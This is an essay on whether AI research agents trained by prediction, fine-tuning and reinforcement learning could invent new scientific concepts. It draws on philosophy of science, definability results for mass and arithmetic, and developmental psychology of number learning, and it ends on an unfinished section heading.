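# Can current AI training methods produce agents that invent new scientific concepts?

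## The question and the training methods it concerns

A scientific concept, such as mass, gene or field, is a unit of thought that sorts things or names a quantity and helps explain phenomena. Science has grown partly by adding new concepts. Now that AI systems do research-level work, researchers disagree about whether systems that learn mainly from human writing could also add new concepts or can only work with existing ones.

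A problem in black-hole physics clearly illustrates the difference. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. One asks for the Page time of a black string, a black hole whose horizon stretches along an extra dimension. The Page time is roughly when the entropy of the radiation leaving a black hole stops growing. Working it out requires finding an earlier paper that treats a similar case in five dimensions, reworking its equations for four, and solving them numerically, with care at the endpoints, where they are difficult to handle. A physicist who had co-written the earlier paper needed about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved this problem and 48 of the other 49, at an average cost of less than three dollars per problem.

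Nobody could have posed that problem in 1970, because physicists did not yet describe black holes as having entropy. In 1972 Jacob Bekenstein conjectured that a black hole has entropy proportional to the area of its horizon. The ideas that black holes have a temperature and emit radiation were introduced in the same way. Astra answered a hard question that was fully stated in known terms, one of which Bekenstein had supplied.

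### Concepts, results, methods and hypotheses

News of AI discoveries tends to mix up several kinds of novelty. A new result is an established statement, usually one that answers an existing question. For example, the Nobel laureate Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi had noticed an unexplained mathematical relation in the physics of jamming, the process by which loose particles lock into a rigid pack. A decade later they proved it with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. The proof involved no radical new theory, according to Skuse (2026) in *Nobel Prize-winning physicist and team use Claude AI*. A new method is a way of getting results. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* credits the model of that name with new analytical methods for difficult physics computations. A new hypothesis is a claim about the world that could turn out false. According to Anthropic, its model Claude Mythos 5 proposed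 a mechanism for a protein of the bacterium *E. coli*, and a laboratory working independently on the same problem then corroborated it.

A concept differs from all of these. It is part of what results and hypotheses are made of, and is not true or false in itself. A mechanism for a protein can be entirely new to biology and still be described in terms that every biologist already knew. But a hypothesis can also introduce a new concept. Bekenstein's conjecture was a hypothesis, since it might have been wrong, and it also brought a new quantity into the physics of black holes. So a report that a model has produced a novel hypothesis doesn't establish whether the model has produced a new concept. That requires examining the terms in which the hypothesis is stated.

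*We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, discusses a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that top scientists were getting useful and novel ideas from the company's spring 2025 models. The commentary credits AI with some huge successes in applied science, above all AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. But it classes them as computational, because people already understood the problem and the machine did a calculation they could not. According to the commentary, better evidence of understanding would be an idea that, once explained in words, makes a person say "I get it now" and go on to further insights. Its examples are natural selection, gravity as the curvature of spacetime, and August Kekulé's realisation that the benzene molecule is a ring.

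The reasons for this demand are fairly practical. A high exam score may only mean that the questions were in the training data, and the originality of a machine's paintings is a matter of taste. A new scientific idea that a laboratory later confirms avoids both problems. Putting the idea into words also lets people apply it to new cases. A predicted protein shape helps whoever needs that protein, whereas a biologist who understands natural selection can apply it to organisms Darwin never saw.

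RAND's requirement is looser than it looks, however. Kekulé's ring was a new arrangement of atoms and bonds, which chemists already had words for, so it is closer to a hypothesis than to a new concept in the strict sense. Requiring words also excludes implicit concepts, which shape a system's behaviour from inside without ever being named. An implicit concept might be real and useful, but others can adopt a concept only once somebody has named or defined it. The requirement is therefore sensible for judging contributions to science, but it is a poor guide to what a network has learned.

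### How a research agent is made

A research agent is an AI system that reads, plans, runs experiments or writes proofs, and writes up the results with little human direction. As of late 2026, developers build these agents in stages, each with a different training objective.

The first stage is prediction. A neural network receives text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce the loss

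L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which means raising the probability of whatever token the text in fact has next. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists the material as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data that other models generated. The only thing rewarded is agreement with that text.

Even this training could produce something that no human wrote down. One possible source is the synthetic data, although the models that produce it learned from people. Another is the network's internal representations. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) points out that models rebuild concepts people recognise in order to encode text efficiently. A network could also learn useful quantities that people have not named, because nothing in the loss rules them out, but the loss does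 not reward the network for reporting them.

Fine-tuning comes next and turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model on worked examples, rewarding it for matching them, and on human preferences, rewarding it for answers that people choose over others. Anthropic, for instance, uses crowd workers to select the answers they prefer. This stage probably leaves the least room for a new concept, because an unfamiliar idea would have to be in the examples already or appear in an answer preferred by a rater who has never seen the idea before.

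Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards works differently. The model tries a problem many times and an automatic check grades each attempt. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) gives the reward in its plainest form: r = V(x, y), where V is a verifier, x the problem and y the attempt, and r is 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise. In a common version of the training, each attempt i in a group gets the score

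Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where r̄ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. The update makes attempts that beat the average more likely and the rest less likely. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, the model can explore different lines of reasoning here, while fine-tuning on examples ties it to a single approved one.

This is a real change for the question of concepts, because the verifier never compares an attempt with human writing. If a model proved a theorem using a definition it had made up, the proof would receive the same reward as one from a textbook. Departing from human text is no longer penalized, but a made-up definition increases the reward only if it makes correct answers more likely.

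There are two obstacles. First, automatic checks exist for mathematics and code, but *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) notes that the approach struggles in open-ended domains. No program can grade whether a proposed concept deserves a place in biology. Second, if every attempt in a group fails, every rᵢ in the formula equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes this as the reason standard training stops improving a model at the limit of what it can already do. If a model succeeds on one attempt with probability p, a group of n attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in a million and n at 16, about one group in 62,500 contains a success.

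Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Most of the evidence comes from comparing a trained model with its base model, the same network before reinforcement learning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* found that trained models did better than their base models when each got a few attempts, but worse when each got tens or hundreds. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) concluded that the usual training method mostly preserves rather than widens the range of solutions the base model could reach.

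In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined which token choices account for the gain from reinforcement learning. On 120 problems from an American mathematics competition, training had raised a small model's success rate on single attempts from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the base model write the solutions, substituting the trained model's preferred token only where the two models' top choices differed, at about 4% of positions. This raised the base model's success rate to 18.4%. Forcing it to begin with the word "Alright", without the substitutions, raised the rate to 13.2%. Much of the gain came from a small number of well-placed choices, though an early choice can change everything that follows it.

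Other researchers interpret the evidence more favourably. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that a base model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. When the reasoning must also be correct, training improves results at every number of attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) reports that models that practise solvable sub-tasks can join them into chains of reasoning that the base model did not produce.

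Neither side measured whether models can invent concepts. The problems had known answers in known terms, and the models that Zhang and colleagues tested are far smaller than those of the leading companies. Even the favourable finding, that skills combine into longer chains, is about combining existing skills in a new order.

Finally, developers give the model tools, a memory and often other copies of itself to work with. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, that produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent had a command line, a file editor and the proof-checking language Lean, but no internet access. The agents claimed tasks and shared notes through a common database, and an automatic grader checked their submissions. Jimenez and colleagues sketch another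 division of labour, in which one agent proposes models, another criticises them, a third tests them against data and a controller coordinates the work.

The model's weights usually don't change during a run like this, so the team has to record what it learns in files and notes. A new concept could plausibly become explicit this way, if one agent coined a term in a note and other agents started using it. Tools also give agents access to facts that no human text contains. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, in a week of largely autonomous work, assembled data on millions of cells from 138 animal species and trained its own model to identify cells with the same role in distantly related species. The Fermat team, by contrast, started with a list of 60 statements to prove and the definitions they use, so its vocabulary was largely in place before the first agent began.

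### Three claims behind "cannot"

People who say that such systems cannot invent concepts may mean that it is impossible in principle, that it is unlikely at any practical cost, or just that it has not happened so far. These claims are easy to confuse. Jimenez and colleagues write that AI is superb at exploring possibilities latent in existing knowledge, while people create new conceptual frames. This could describe a permanent limit or the state of AI in 2026. The second reading seems closer to what they mean, since they add that none of their categories is eternal.

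*LLMs can't jump* (2026) claims that language models are "structurally incapable" of the leap that scientific invention needs, from a surprising fact to a new hypothesis that would explain it. Failed attempts, however many, can't prove that something is impossible in principle. Proving it would take an argument that some feature of these systems rules out every new concept, at every stage of the training pipeline. For example, a limit on what models can learn from prediction might not hold once they are also trained with checkable rewards or given a laboratory. One clear success would refute the claim, even if the concept were already known to science. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether a model that knows only the physics before general relativity could arrive at the theory.

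Assessing the claim about cost requires knowing how many attempts and how much money it takes to get one useful concept, and whether that figure falls as models grow. Calculating how often every attempt in a group fails is relevant because it shows how training can fail to reach something that is possible. Failures count as evidence for this claim if someone has recorded the number of attempts, while a single success would barely affect the claim. There is also no agreed human baseline. Physicists aren't considered incapable of inventing concepts, even though thousands of them may work for decades between one new fundamental quantity and the next.

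The evidence on whether agents have already invented new scientific concepts is changing quickly. In October 2026 Chandra and colleagues wrote that autonomous agents had achieved no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. They suggested that this was because a physicist has to construct a theory, find the right question to ask of it and turn that question into a calculation before there is any answer to check. In their experience agents also showed little taste in choosing problems, though they had not measured this and made no forecast from it. The following month, Anthropic's *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026) announced results that bear on the search for a theory of quantum gravity. One completed a calculation that physicists had set up more than twenty years earlier. These results weaken the remark about breakthroughs but not the one about constructing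 theories and finding questions, because both problems were already open. The AI proofs of 2026 in mathematics need to be examined in the same way.

Surveys of working scientists can help too. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints to judge ideas that language models had derived from their papers, and 6,749 took part. The word "contemporary" in the title limits the finding to AI systems of that time. One undisputed invention would disprove the claim that AI has not yet invented a scientific concept, but RAND's commentary gives a reason to expect disputes. Researchers pass ideas back and forth with a model until nobody can tell whose they were. Even with a complete record of who wrote what, readers could still disagree about whether an idea was a new concept or an old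 one under a new name.

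## What makes a scientific concept new

In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the philosopher Margaret Boden (2009) calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if it is new to the world. She thinks psychological creativity matters more for understanding how minds work, because a student who works out natural selection alone has done much the same thinking as Darwin. Likewise, an AI system that arrived at the concept of the gene from earlier evidence would have shown that it can invent scientific concepts. In Boden's *Creativity in a Nutshell*, a girl who has never read *Macbeth* compares sleep to knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl deserves the credit unless someone had already given her one of the key ideas while talking about the subject. Text-trained models learn mainly by predicting human writing, and their training data includes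 most published science, so their psychological creativity is hard to establish.

Boden also sorts creativity into three kinds by how the idea comes about. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity works within what Boden calls a conceptual space, a style of thinking with mostly unstated rules, and finds things that the rules always allowed. A chemist who identifies one more molecule of a known type is exploring. Transformational creativity changes or drops one of the rules, which makes possible ideas that nobody could have had before. Boden's example is the structure of benzene. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, which ruled out a ring. Kekulé's proposal that benzene is a ring opened up aromatic chemistry.

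Kekulé's ring needed no new terms, so a transformation in Boden's sense need not add to the conceptual vocabulary, the stock of concepts people can use to state things. The distinction between exploration and transformation is also imprecise. Boden concedes that any rule change, however trivial, permits structures that were impossible before, so somebody has to judge whether a change is superficial or fundamental. One critic, Geraint Wiggins, goes further and treats transformation as exploration of possible sets of rules. Boden replies that exploration keeps all the initial rules while transformation changes some. That reply works for chess, where the rules are written down, but is less useful for nineteenth-century chemistry, where they weren't.

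### Changing the kinds

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn came to describe scientific revolutions as changes in how a science sorts things into kinds. In *The Road Since Structure* (Kuhn, 1990), he points out that two kinds may not share members unless one kind includes the other. For example, no dog is also a cat. When naturalists meet a creature that fits two existing kinds, like the duck-billed platypus, they have to redesign part of the classification rather than just add a word.

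"Planet" works the same way. Ptolemaic astronomers classed the Sun and Moon as planets, but not the Earth. Copernicans classed the Earth as a planet, the Sun as a star and the Moon as a satellite. Both groups counted Mars as a planet, so the two kinds overlap without either containing the other, and no single classification can include both. Kuhn concludes that the Copernican statement "planets travel around the sun" has no equivalent in Ptolemaic terms. He redefines revolutionary science as developments that change the local classification, and normal science as developments that leave it unchanged.

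On Kuhn's account of learning, a Ptolemaic astronomer could have understood the phrase "the bodies that circle the Sun" without having the category a Copernican astronomer reasons with. *Kuhn's mature philosophy of science and cognitive psychology* (Andersen, Barker and Chen, 1996) describes how people acquire kinds from examples and contrasts, the way a child learns ducks, geese and swans by pointing and being corrected. Two people can sort the birds identically while one relies on beaks and the other on necks, so a phrase that picks out the right objects may not capture the category someone has learned. Definitions are also limited because they apply to concepts that somebody has put into words, and much of what a scientist or a neural network has learned may not be in that form.

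The philosopher Paul Thagard replaced Kuhn's two categories with a scale. *Taking Up Thagard's Challenge* (Bozdag and De Benedetto, 2022) presents it as eight steps, from the mildest change to the most radical.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Adding an instance | That blob in the distance is a whale |
| Adding a rule | Whales eat sardines |
| Adding a part | Whales have spleens |
| Adding a kind relation | A dolphin is a kind of whale |
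| Adding a concept | "Narwhal" or "sound wave" |
| Collapsing a distinction | Darwin merges species and varieties |
| Reorganising the hierarchy | Darwin moves humans in among the animals |
| Changing the principle of sorting | Darwin sorts by descent instead of by form |

Thagard held that the standard logical models of belief change, which add and remove single beliefs, can handle only the first two steps, because the others rearrange a whole structure. Bozdag and De Benedetto built a formal system that revises concepts and the links between them, and it reproduces every step except the last.

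Adding a concept ranks only in the middle of this scale, below all of Darwin's changes, which mostly rearranged concepts that biologists already had. So whether an agent has invented a new concept and whether it has changed a science radically are separate questions. The fifth step also covers very different cases. A zoologist can explain "narwhal" as a small Arctic whale with a long tusk, while "sound wave" came with a theory of what sound is. To tell such cases apart, we have to ask whether people could already have said the same thing in the old vocabulary.

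### Mass, and what a definition can hide

Take 100 bodies and let them interact two at a time, isolated from everything else. Each pair accelerates in opposite directions, and for any given pair the ratio of the two accelerations is always the same. The physicist Ernst Mach used that ratio to define mass. In the form given by Dale (2018), in *Operationalism Meets Modal Logic*, the mass of B relative to A is

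m_B / m_A = −a_A / a_B,

where a_A and a_B are the accelerations. If A speeds up three times as fast as B, then B has three times the mass.

A hundred bodies make 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. A physicist without the concept of mass would have a table of 4,950 acceleration ratios and no reason to expect one entry to constrain another. A physicist with the concept can take body 1 as the unit of mass and measure only its 99 ratios with the others. If body 2 has a mass of 3 and body 3 a mass of 6, body 2 should accelerate twice as fast as body 3 when the two interact. The physicist can predict all 4,851 remaining ratios this way from the 99 measured ones.

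The predictions depend on a fact about the world. Write r(i, j) for the mass of body j relative to body i, measured from that pair alone. The 99 numbers are enough only if

r(i, j) × r(j, k) = r(i, k)

for every three bodies, and nothing in Mach's definition guarantees this. The ratios could have gone round in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors. Zanchini and Barletta (2006), in *An improvement of Mach's definition of mass*, close the gap by proving, from a version of Newton's third law, that the ratio of two masses does not depend on the body chosen as reference.

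*The definability of physical concepts* (Sant'Anna, 2005) sets out logicians' two classical requirements for a definition. It must be eliminable, so that the old terms can replace the new one wherever it occurs. It must also be non-creative, so that it doesn't let anyone prove a statement in the old terms that they couldn't prove before. "Mass" passes the first test here, since "the ratio measured against body 1" can replace it. It fails the second, because assigning one number to each body yields 4,851 predictions about accelerations that the 99 measurements did not imply. But mass passes both tests once physicists accept the multiplication rule as a law, which they can state entirely in terms of accelerations. On this reading, mass can be fully defined in the existing vocabulary, and it arrived together with a new law. BACON, an early discovery program, introduced quantities of this sort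 from tables of numbers.

Not everyone accepts that mass is definable. C. G. Pendse objected in the late 1930s that an observer who only watches a system of many bodies may be unable to recover their masses. Dale states the result for eight or more particles, where at least two assignments of masses can fit the motions after any finite number of observations. Mach could answer that the physicist is free to take two bodies aside and let them interact. Dale builds on this answer to propose a weaker notion of definability, which requires only that a suitable experiment is possible for every body and always gives a single answer. Mass is definable in this sense in a simplified mechanics where bodies interact only by contact.

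Sant'Anna reports that mass cannot be defined from the other terms in one axiomatic version of Newtonian mechanics. The proof uses a method due to the logician Alessandro Padoa. A concept is not fixed by the other terms if two situations satisfy all the axioms and differ only in that concept. A single particle drifting with no force on it is an example. Its mass could be 1 or 2, and since force equals mass times acceleration and both force and acceleration are zero, the axioms hold either way. By this test, mass is an expressive addition, a concept that cannot be spelled out in the existing vocabulary and that lets people say new things. The result of the test depends on whether the existing vocabulary covers only the motions that occur or also the results that possible experiments would give.

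Even a good definition leaves things out. Einstein's *Princeton Lectures* distinguish mass as resistance to acceleration from mass as the response to gravity. Experiments had shown that the two were equal to very high accuracy, but classical mechanics did not explain why. Only someone with both concepts could notice that their equality needed an explanation.

### What addition cannot say

Mathematicians can prove that some concepts in arithmetic cannot be defined in a given formal language. Presburger arithmetic, for example, is the theory of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on with addition but without multiplication. Its formulas can use addition, equality, "and", "or", "not", "for every number" and "there is a number". These are enough to define the even numbers: x is even if there is a number y such that x = y + y. A similar formula defines the multiples of any other fixed number.

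No formula in the language of addition defines the square numbers. Any set that this language can define must eventually repeat, meaning that beyond some point there is a fixed step p such that n belongs to the set exactly when n + p does. The squares have no such step because the gaps between them (1, 3, 5, 7 and so on) keep growing. With multiplication, the definition takes one line: x is a square if there is a y such that x = y × y. "Even" is therefore a definable concept in the language of addition, while multiplication is an expressive addition to it. An algorithm can decide whether any statement about addition alone is true, but no algorithm can do so once multiplication is included.

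Adding a concept that seems modest can make much more powerful concepts definable. Suppose mathematicians add only the concept "is a square" to Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but not multiplication. They can then define y as the square of x when y is a square and the next square after it is y + 2x + 1. They can use squaring to define multiplication, since (x + y)² = x² + y² + 2xy.

Multiplication is undefinable in this language even though children learn it as repeated addition. The language can express y + y + y, but not "y added to itself y times", because the length of that sum varies. Multiplication becomes definable in a stronger logic, where formulas can also refer to sets of pairs of numbers. Undefinability is always relative to a list of terms and a logic. Sant'Anna therefore argues that proofs about whether a physical concept is definable are possible only within an axiomatic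 system. Biologists in 1850 had no such system, so nobody can prove that "gene" was undefinable in their vocabulary, though historians can make a good case.

Mathematicians can define nearly all of their concepts in terms of sets, including those that changed the subject. If a concept counted as new only when existing terms couldn't define it, modern mathematics would have produced hardly any new concepts in a century. A definable concept can therefore be a major invention, and we need some other criterion to distinguish important concepts from abbreviations.

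### Four hard cases

Negative numbers can be defined using the whole numbers from 0 up, although they look like an expressive addition because x + 5 = 3 has no solution among those numbers. A pair of whole numbers (a, b) can represent the difference a − b, and two pairs (a, b) and (c, d) represent the same number when a + d = b + c. The solution to the equation is then (3, 5), which is the same number as (0, 2), or minus two. Every statement about negative numbers can be translated into a statement about pairs. However, mathematicians used negative numbers for centuries before anyone gave this construction, and those who first accepted them had to give up the idea that a number counts things. Giving up that idea would count as a transformation in Boden's scheme.

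Entropy resembles mass. In Rudolf Clausius's thermodynamics, the change in a system's entropy is the heat it absorbs divided by its temperature, added up along a reversible process. Heat and temperature were existing concepts, but the definition works only because, by a law of nature, every reversible process between the same two states gives the same total. Ludwig Boltzmann later defined entropy by the number of microscopic arrangements compatible with what an observer can measure. This definition cannot be stated in terms of heat and temperature alone, so it is an expressive addition to the older thermodynamics, though it is definable in a physics that already has molecules and probabilities.

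The helicopter was a great invention, but the concept behind it was rather ordinary. People could describe it in existing words, as "an aircraft lifted by powered rotating blades", before anyone could build one. The difficulty was in the engineering. Counting the novel devices that AI designs would therefore not measure conceptual novelty.

A new name for an old idea is, in principle, the easiest case to judge. Some graph theorists write "valency" and others write "degree", and swapping the words changes no statement or proof. In practice, a reader may need to know a whole literature to recognise the old idea. A concept can also change while its name stays the same, as happened with "planet". A program that searched papers for newly coined terms would therefore count some old concepts as new and miss some new ones.

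### Implicit and explicit concepts

In *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* (2025, revised March 2026), the mathematician Asvin G. proposes an account of what a good definition contributes. The essay treats problem-solving as a search through possible moves and defines a concept as anything that reshapes the search. An implicit concept changes which moves the solver tries first but not which moves are available. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo has many implicit concepts in its network. An explicit concept adds new moves.

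One of the essay's examples asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares of a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed. Trying arrangements is a poor way to find out, because each failure rules out only that arrangement. Colouring the board shows that it can't be done, because every domino covers one square of each colour, but the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other. Leonhard Euler did something similar for the seven bridges of Königsberg. Instead of continuing to look for a walk that crossed each bridge once, he counted the bridges at each piece of land.

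The argument about AI has three premises. The first is that some problems are practically unsolvable in the vocabulary in which they arise, since just ten steps with a hundred choices each give 10²⁰ paths. The second is that the solver of such a problem has to create the missing concept while working on the problem. The third is that current systems can't do this, because their concepts stay fixed during any one episode of reasoning, and reinforcement learning between episodes adds only implicit concepts.

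The first premise is right about the effort involved, but Asvin G. goes too far in calling the necessary computation "inexpressible" in the old vocabulary. Euler's concept was definable in that vocabulary, since anyone in Königsberg could have counted the bridges touching an island. Euler saw that whether this count was odd or even decided the question. The second premise holds for a solver facing a problem that no earlier concept fits, but mathematicians often borrow the concept they need from another field.

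The third premise describes AlphaGo well but fits language models badly. A model with fixed weights can still add to its vocabulary, because it can write a definition early in its working, name it and use it hundreds of lines later. Asvin G. applies the same premise to AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem prover, on the ground that Lean is a fixed framework. But Lean's rules allow new definitions, and a prover that adds one has new moves available from the next line on. Such a definition is explicit, since it has a name, a person can read it and another agent can import it. It also outlasts the episode if the agent has a memory or shared notes.

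This refutes the claim that such systems form only implicit concepts, but it does not show that the definitions they write are good. The essay offers useful criteria for judging that. A good concept makes each step more informative, helps with a whole family of problems, breaks hard problems into parts that a solver can check, makes it possible to ask new questions, and connects separate fields. Colouring does well on the first criterion, and the concept of a graph, which grew out of Euler's bridges, does well on all five. A definition that a model writes for a single proof may help only in that proof, which would make it closer to a trick by these criteria. The essay's remark that AI systems were not yet proving deep theorems is out of date since the AI proofs of 2026. The rest of its argument depends on how good model-written definitions are, which is an empirical question, and the essay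 reports no experiment that tests them against its criteria.

The essay suggests three ways for machines to create explicit concepts. A program could look for structures that recur across many proofs and turn them into definitions, so the resulting concepts would always be definable. Researchers could extract implicit concepts from a network and write them down. Or a system could design new axiomatic frameworks and judge them by how much mathematics they make possible, which is the only one of the three approaches aimed directly at expressive additions.

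### Do fixed tools fix the domain?

Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*. They accept that language-model agents can show two of Boden's three kinds of creativity, combinational and exploratory. But they argue that an agent working with predetermined tools cannot achieve the third, transformational creativity, because the people who made those tools built in the field's current understanding. They acknowledge that recent agents can write new tools. But a language model writes those tools, and in their view a probabilistic model of human language can only fill gaps in what already exists.

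The argument from tools is persuasive only for a narrow set of tools. An agent that could only call a routine for adding and comparing whole numbers would be limited to something like Presburger arithmetic. But most research agents have a command line and a programming language, so they can carry out any computation that time and memory permit. Instruments don't confine their users to the theory behind them either. Galileo used a known device, the telescope, to see moons circling Jupiter, which the Ptolemaic scheme had no category for. The second argument, about learning from human language, is therefore more important, and it would apply whatever tools the agent had.

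Franceschelli and Musolesi list deriving a novel non-Euclidean geometry, their example of the purest creativity, among the achievements that would convince them. But nineteenth-century mathematicians built one such geometry inside Euclid's by reinterpreting "line" and "distance" within a disc, so this famous transformation of geometry was definable in the old terms. Requiring both a transformation and an expressive addition from a machine therefore sets a higher standard than this case met.

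### The objection that everything is recombination

A critic can object that none of these distinctions matters, because every concept is a recombination at some level. *How are Scientific Concepts Birthed?* (Aguilar and Aguirre, 2025) gives this view some support. It reconstructs Einstein's path to the relativity of time as a chain of formal rules, such as preserving a property while changing a concept, and uses a program to assemble the chain. If even the relativity of time is a composition of simpler steps, every new concept might be a recombination.

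Calling a concept a recombination of existing parts is informative only if the parts and the permitted ways of joining them are listed before looking at the result. If the parts can be letters, every possible book is a recombination of the alphabet, including *On the Origin of Species*, and the description cannot identify a limit on machines or a difference between machines and people. Presburger arithmetic does have such a list, and no permitted combination of its parts defines the set of square numbers. Aguilar and Aguirre derived their program's rules from studying how physicists had reasoned, so the program shows that the right parts are sufficient but leaves open how a physicist would come to have them.

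Calling something "mere" recombination also underrates the work involved. Boden notes that combining ideas is unlike shaking marbles in a bag, because the result is worth keeping only if the ideas have an intelligible link. In 2009 she considered combination the hardest of the three kinds of creativity for a computer, because it draws on the huge store of associations an adult has built up. Text-trained models now have a store of that size, which is a good reason to expect combination to be their strength.

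There is also a way for old symbols to carry a new meaning. Two lines are enough to introduce multiplication to someone who knows only addition:

x × 0 = 0
x × (y + 1) = (x × y) + x

Only the sign × is unfamiliar here, and because it appears on both sides of the second line, it can't be eliminated by substitution. Yet the two lines together fix the value of every product. Applied repeatedly, they turn 3 × 2 into 3 × 1 + 3 and then into 0 + 3 + 3, which is 6. The string of symbols is a recombination, but no formula of the old language could express its meaning. The philosopher Jerry Fodor challenged theories of learning to explain how a learner could come to grasp such a meaning, starting from a language that cannot express it.

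## How a learner could gain a concept it cannot yet express

In a classic kind of psychology experiment, people look at shapes of different sizes and colours and try to work out what the experimenter means by a made-up word such as "dax". Suppose a dax is anything that is small or red. A participant might start with the guess "small things", then see a large red dax and switch to "small or red things". Fodor thought that all concept learning had to work like this, and that it therefore never produces a truly new concept. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, trace the argument through his writings from 1975 to 2008. Its core has three premises:

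1. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses about it and testing them against evidence.
2. A learner can state a hypothesis only in concepts it already has.
3. No combination of other concepts spells out a basic concept.

The participant could state the right hypothesis about "dax" because they already had the concepts "small", "red" and "or". But a learner can't frame the hypothesis that some word applies to red things without already having the concept "red". So nobody can learn a basic concept, and learning can't increase what a mind can express.

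This 1975 version of the argument rules out learning that adds to what a learner can express, but it seems to leave room for definable concepts, which a learner can assemble from parts. In 1981 Fodor extended the argument to nearly every concept with a word of its own. He argued that these concepts are basic, because attempts to define everyday words in simpler terms had almost always failed. The concept "carburettor" would then have to be innate, with experience only triggering it. He wrote of this version, "I am not convinced myself." In 2008 he dropped the exception for definable concepts, arguing that anyone who can consider the hypothesis "green or triangular" already has that concept.

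### An argument about every learner

The premises of Fodor's argument apply to any learner, human or machine. Rule and Piantadosi point out that these include deep neural networks, because a network's design fixes the possible weight settings and training only selects one of them. A critic who uses the argument to show that an AI system could never have come up with the concept of the gene also has to accept that no biologist ever learned it.

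The critic could reply that people are born with such concepts and machines are not. But evolution would then have had to equip Stone Age hunters with "gene" and "carburettor", and the philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that it could not have anticipated every future environment. In 2008 Fodor suggested instead that a person first learns a stereotype, and then a process in the brain that isn't learning turns it into a concept. He called this "a kind of thing that our sort of brain tissue just does". If only brain tissue could do it, people and machines would differ, but the three premises don't support that claim about brains. Fodor also said very little about how the process works.

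People acquire concepts like the gene, so many psychologists conclude that at least one premise is false. Finding out which one would help identify what a machine needs to acquire such concepts.

### Learning to count

The developmental psychologist Susan Carey argues in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (2011) that learners can acquire symbols before they have the concepts those symbols will express. She calls this process bootstrapping, after the impossible feat of lifting yourself by your own bootstraps. Carey (2004) kept the name partly because the theory explains kinds of learning that many people had argued were impossible.

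Her main example is number. Infants have two systems for quantity. One tracks individual objects, up to about three or four at a time. The other estimates larger quantities but is too rough to distinguish 10 from 11. Toddlers also learn the difference between singular and plural. Even together, these abilities are not enough to represent exactly seven.

Shortly after their second birthday, American middle-class children learn to recite "one, two, three, four" while touching objects one by one. At this stage the words mean no more to them than "a, b, c, d". Researchers test whether a child understands the number words by asking for a certain number of objects. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, describe a "two-knower" as a child who correctly gives one or two objects but grabs a handful when asked for any larger number, despite being able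 to recite much more of the list.

Children learn the first few number words slowly. They work out what "one" means, then "two" seven to nine months later, then "three" and sometimes "four". At about three and a half, instead of learning "five" and "six" in the same way, they suddenly understand how counting works and can use it to find the meaning of every word on their counting list. The change shows up across many tasks. Before it, for example, children can't say how many objects there are after one is added to a set of five.

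In Carey's account, the memorised list is a placeholder, a series of symbols that have an order but hardly any meaning. The child separately learns what the first few words mean by matching them to remembered sets of one, two and three things. The child then notices that counting a set of three ends on "three", the word they already use for a set of that size. This prompts the child to line up the list with the remembered sets. For the words the child knows, each step along the list corresponds to one more object in the set. The child infers that the same holds for the rest of the list, so "seven" comes to mean one more than "six".

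Children now have an exact meaning for "seven", which neither infant system could supply, but they don't yet have the full concept of a whole number. They take about another six months to connect the list with their sense of rough quantity, and only later realise that there is no highest number. Adults in cultures without a count list, such as the Pirahã of the Amazon, show no sign of exact concepts for larger numbers, which supports Carey's view that the list itself helps people form these concepts.

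Carey thinks scientists bootstrap too, and cites Nersessian's study of Maxwell among other examples. Johannes Kepler suspected that the Sun somehow drives the planets, and he coined the term *vis motrix* for whatever drives them. He spent years working out its properties through analogies with light and magnetism, and the concept became an ancestor of Newton's gravity. But Kepler had to make up his own placeholder, whereas children get theirs from adults. The number list is also an unusually good placeholder, because earlier generations had already shaped it to fit the concept. So the counting studies are good evidence that a learner can acquire a concept its teachers have, but weaker evidence about how anyone invents one.

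### Does the last step assume the answer?

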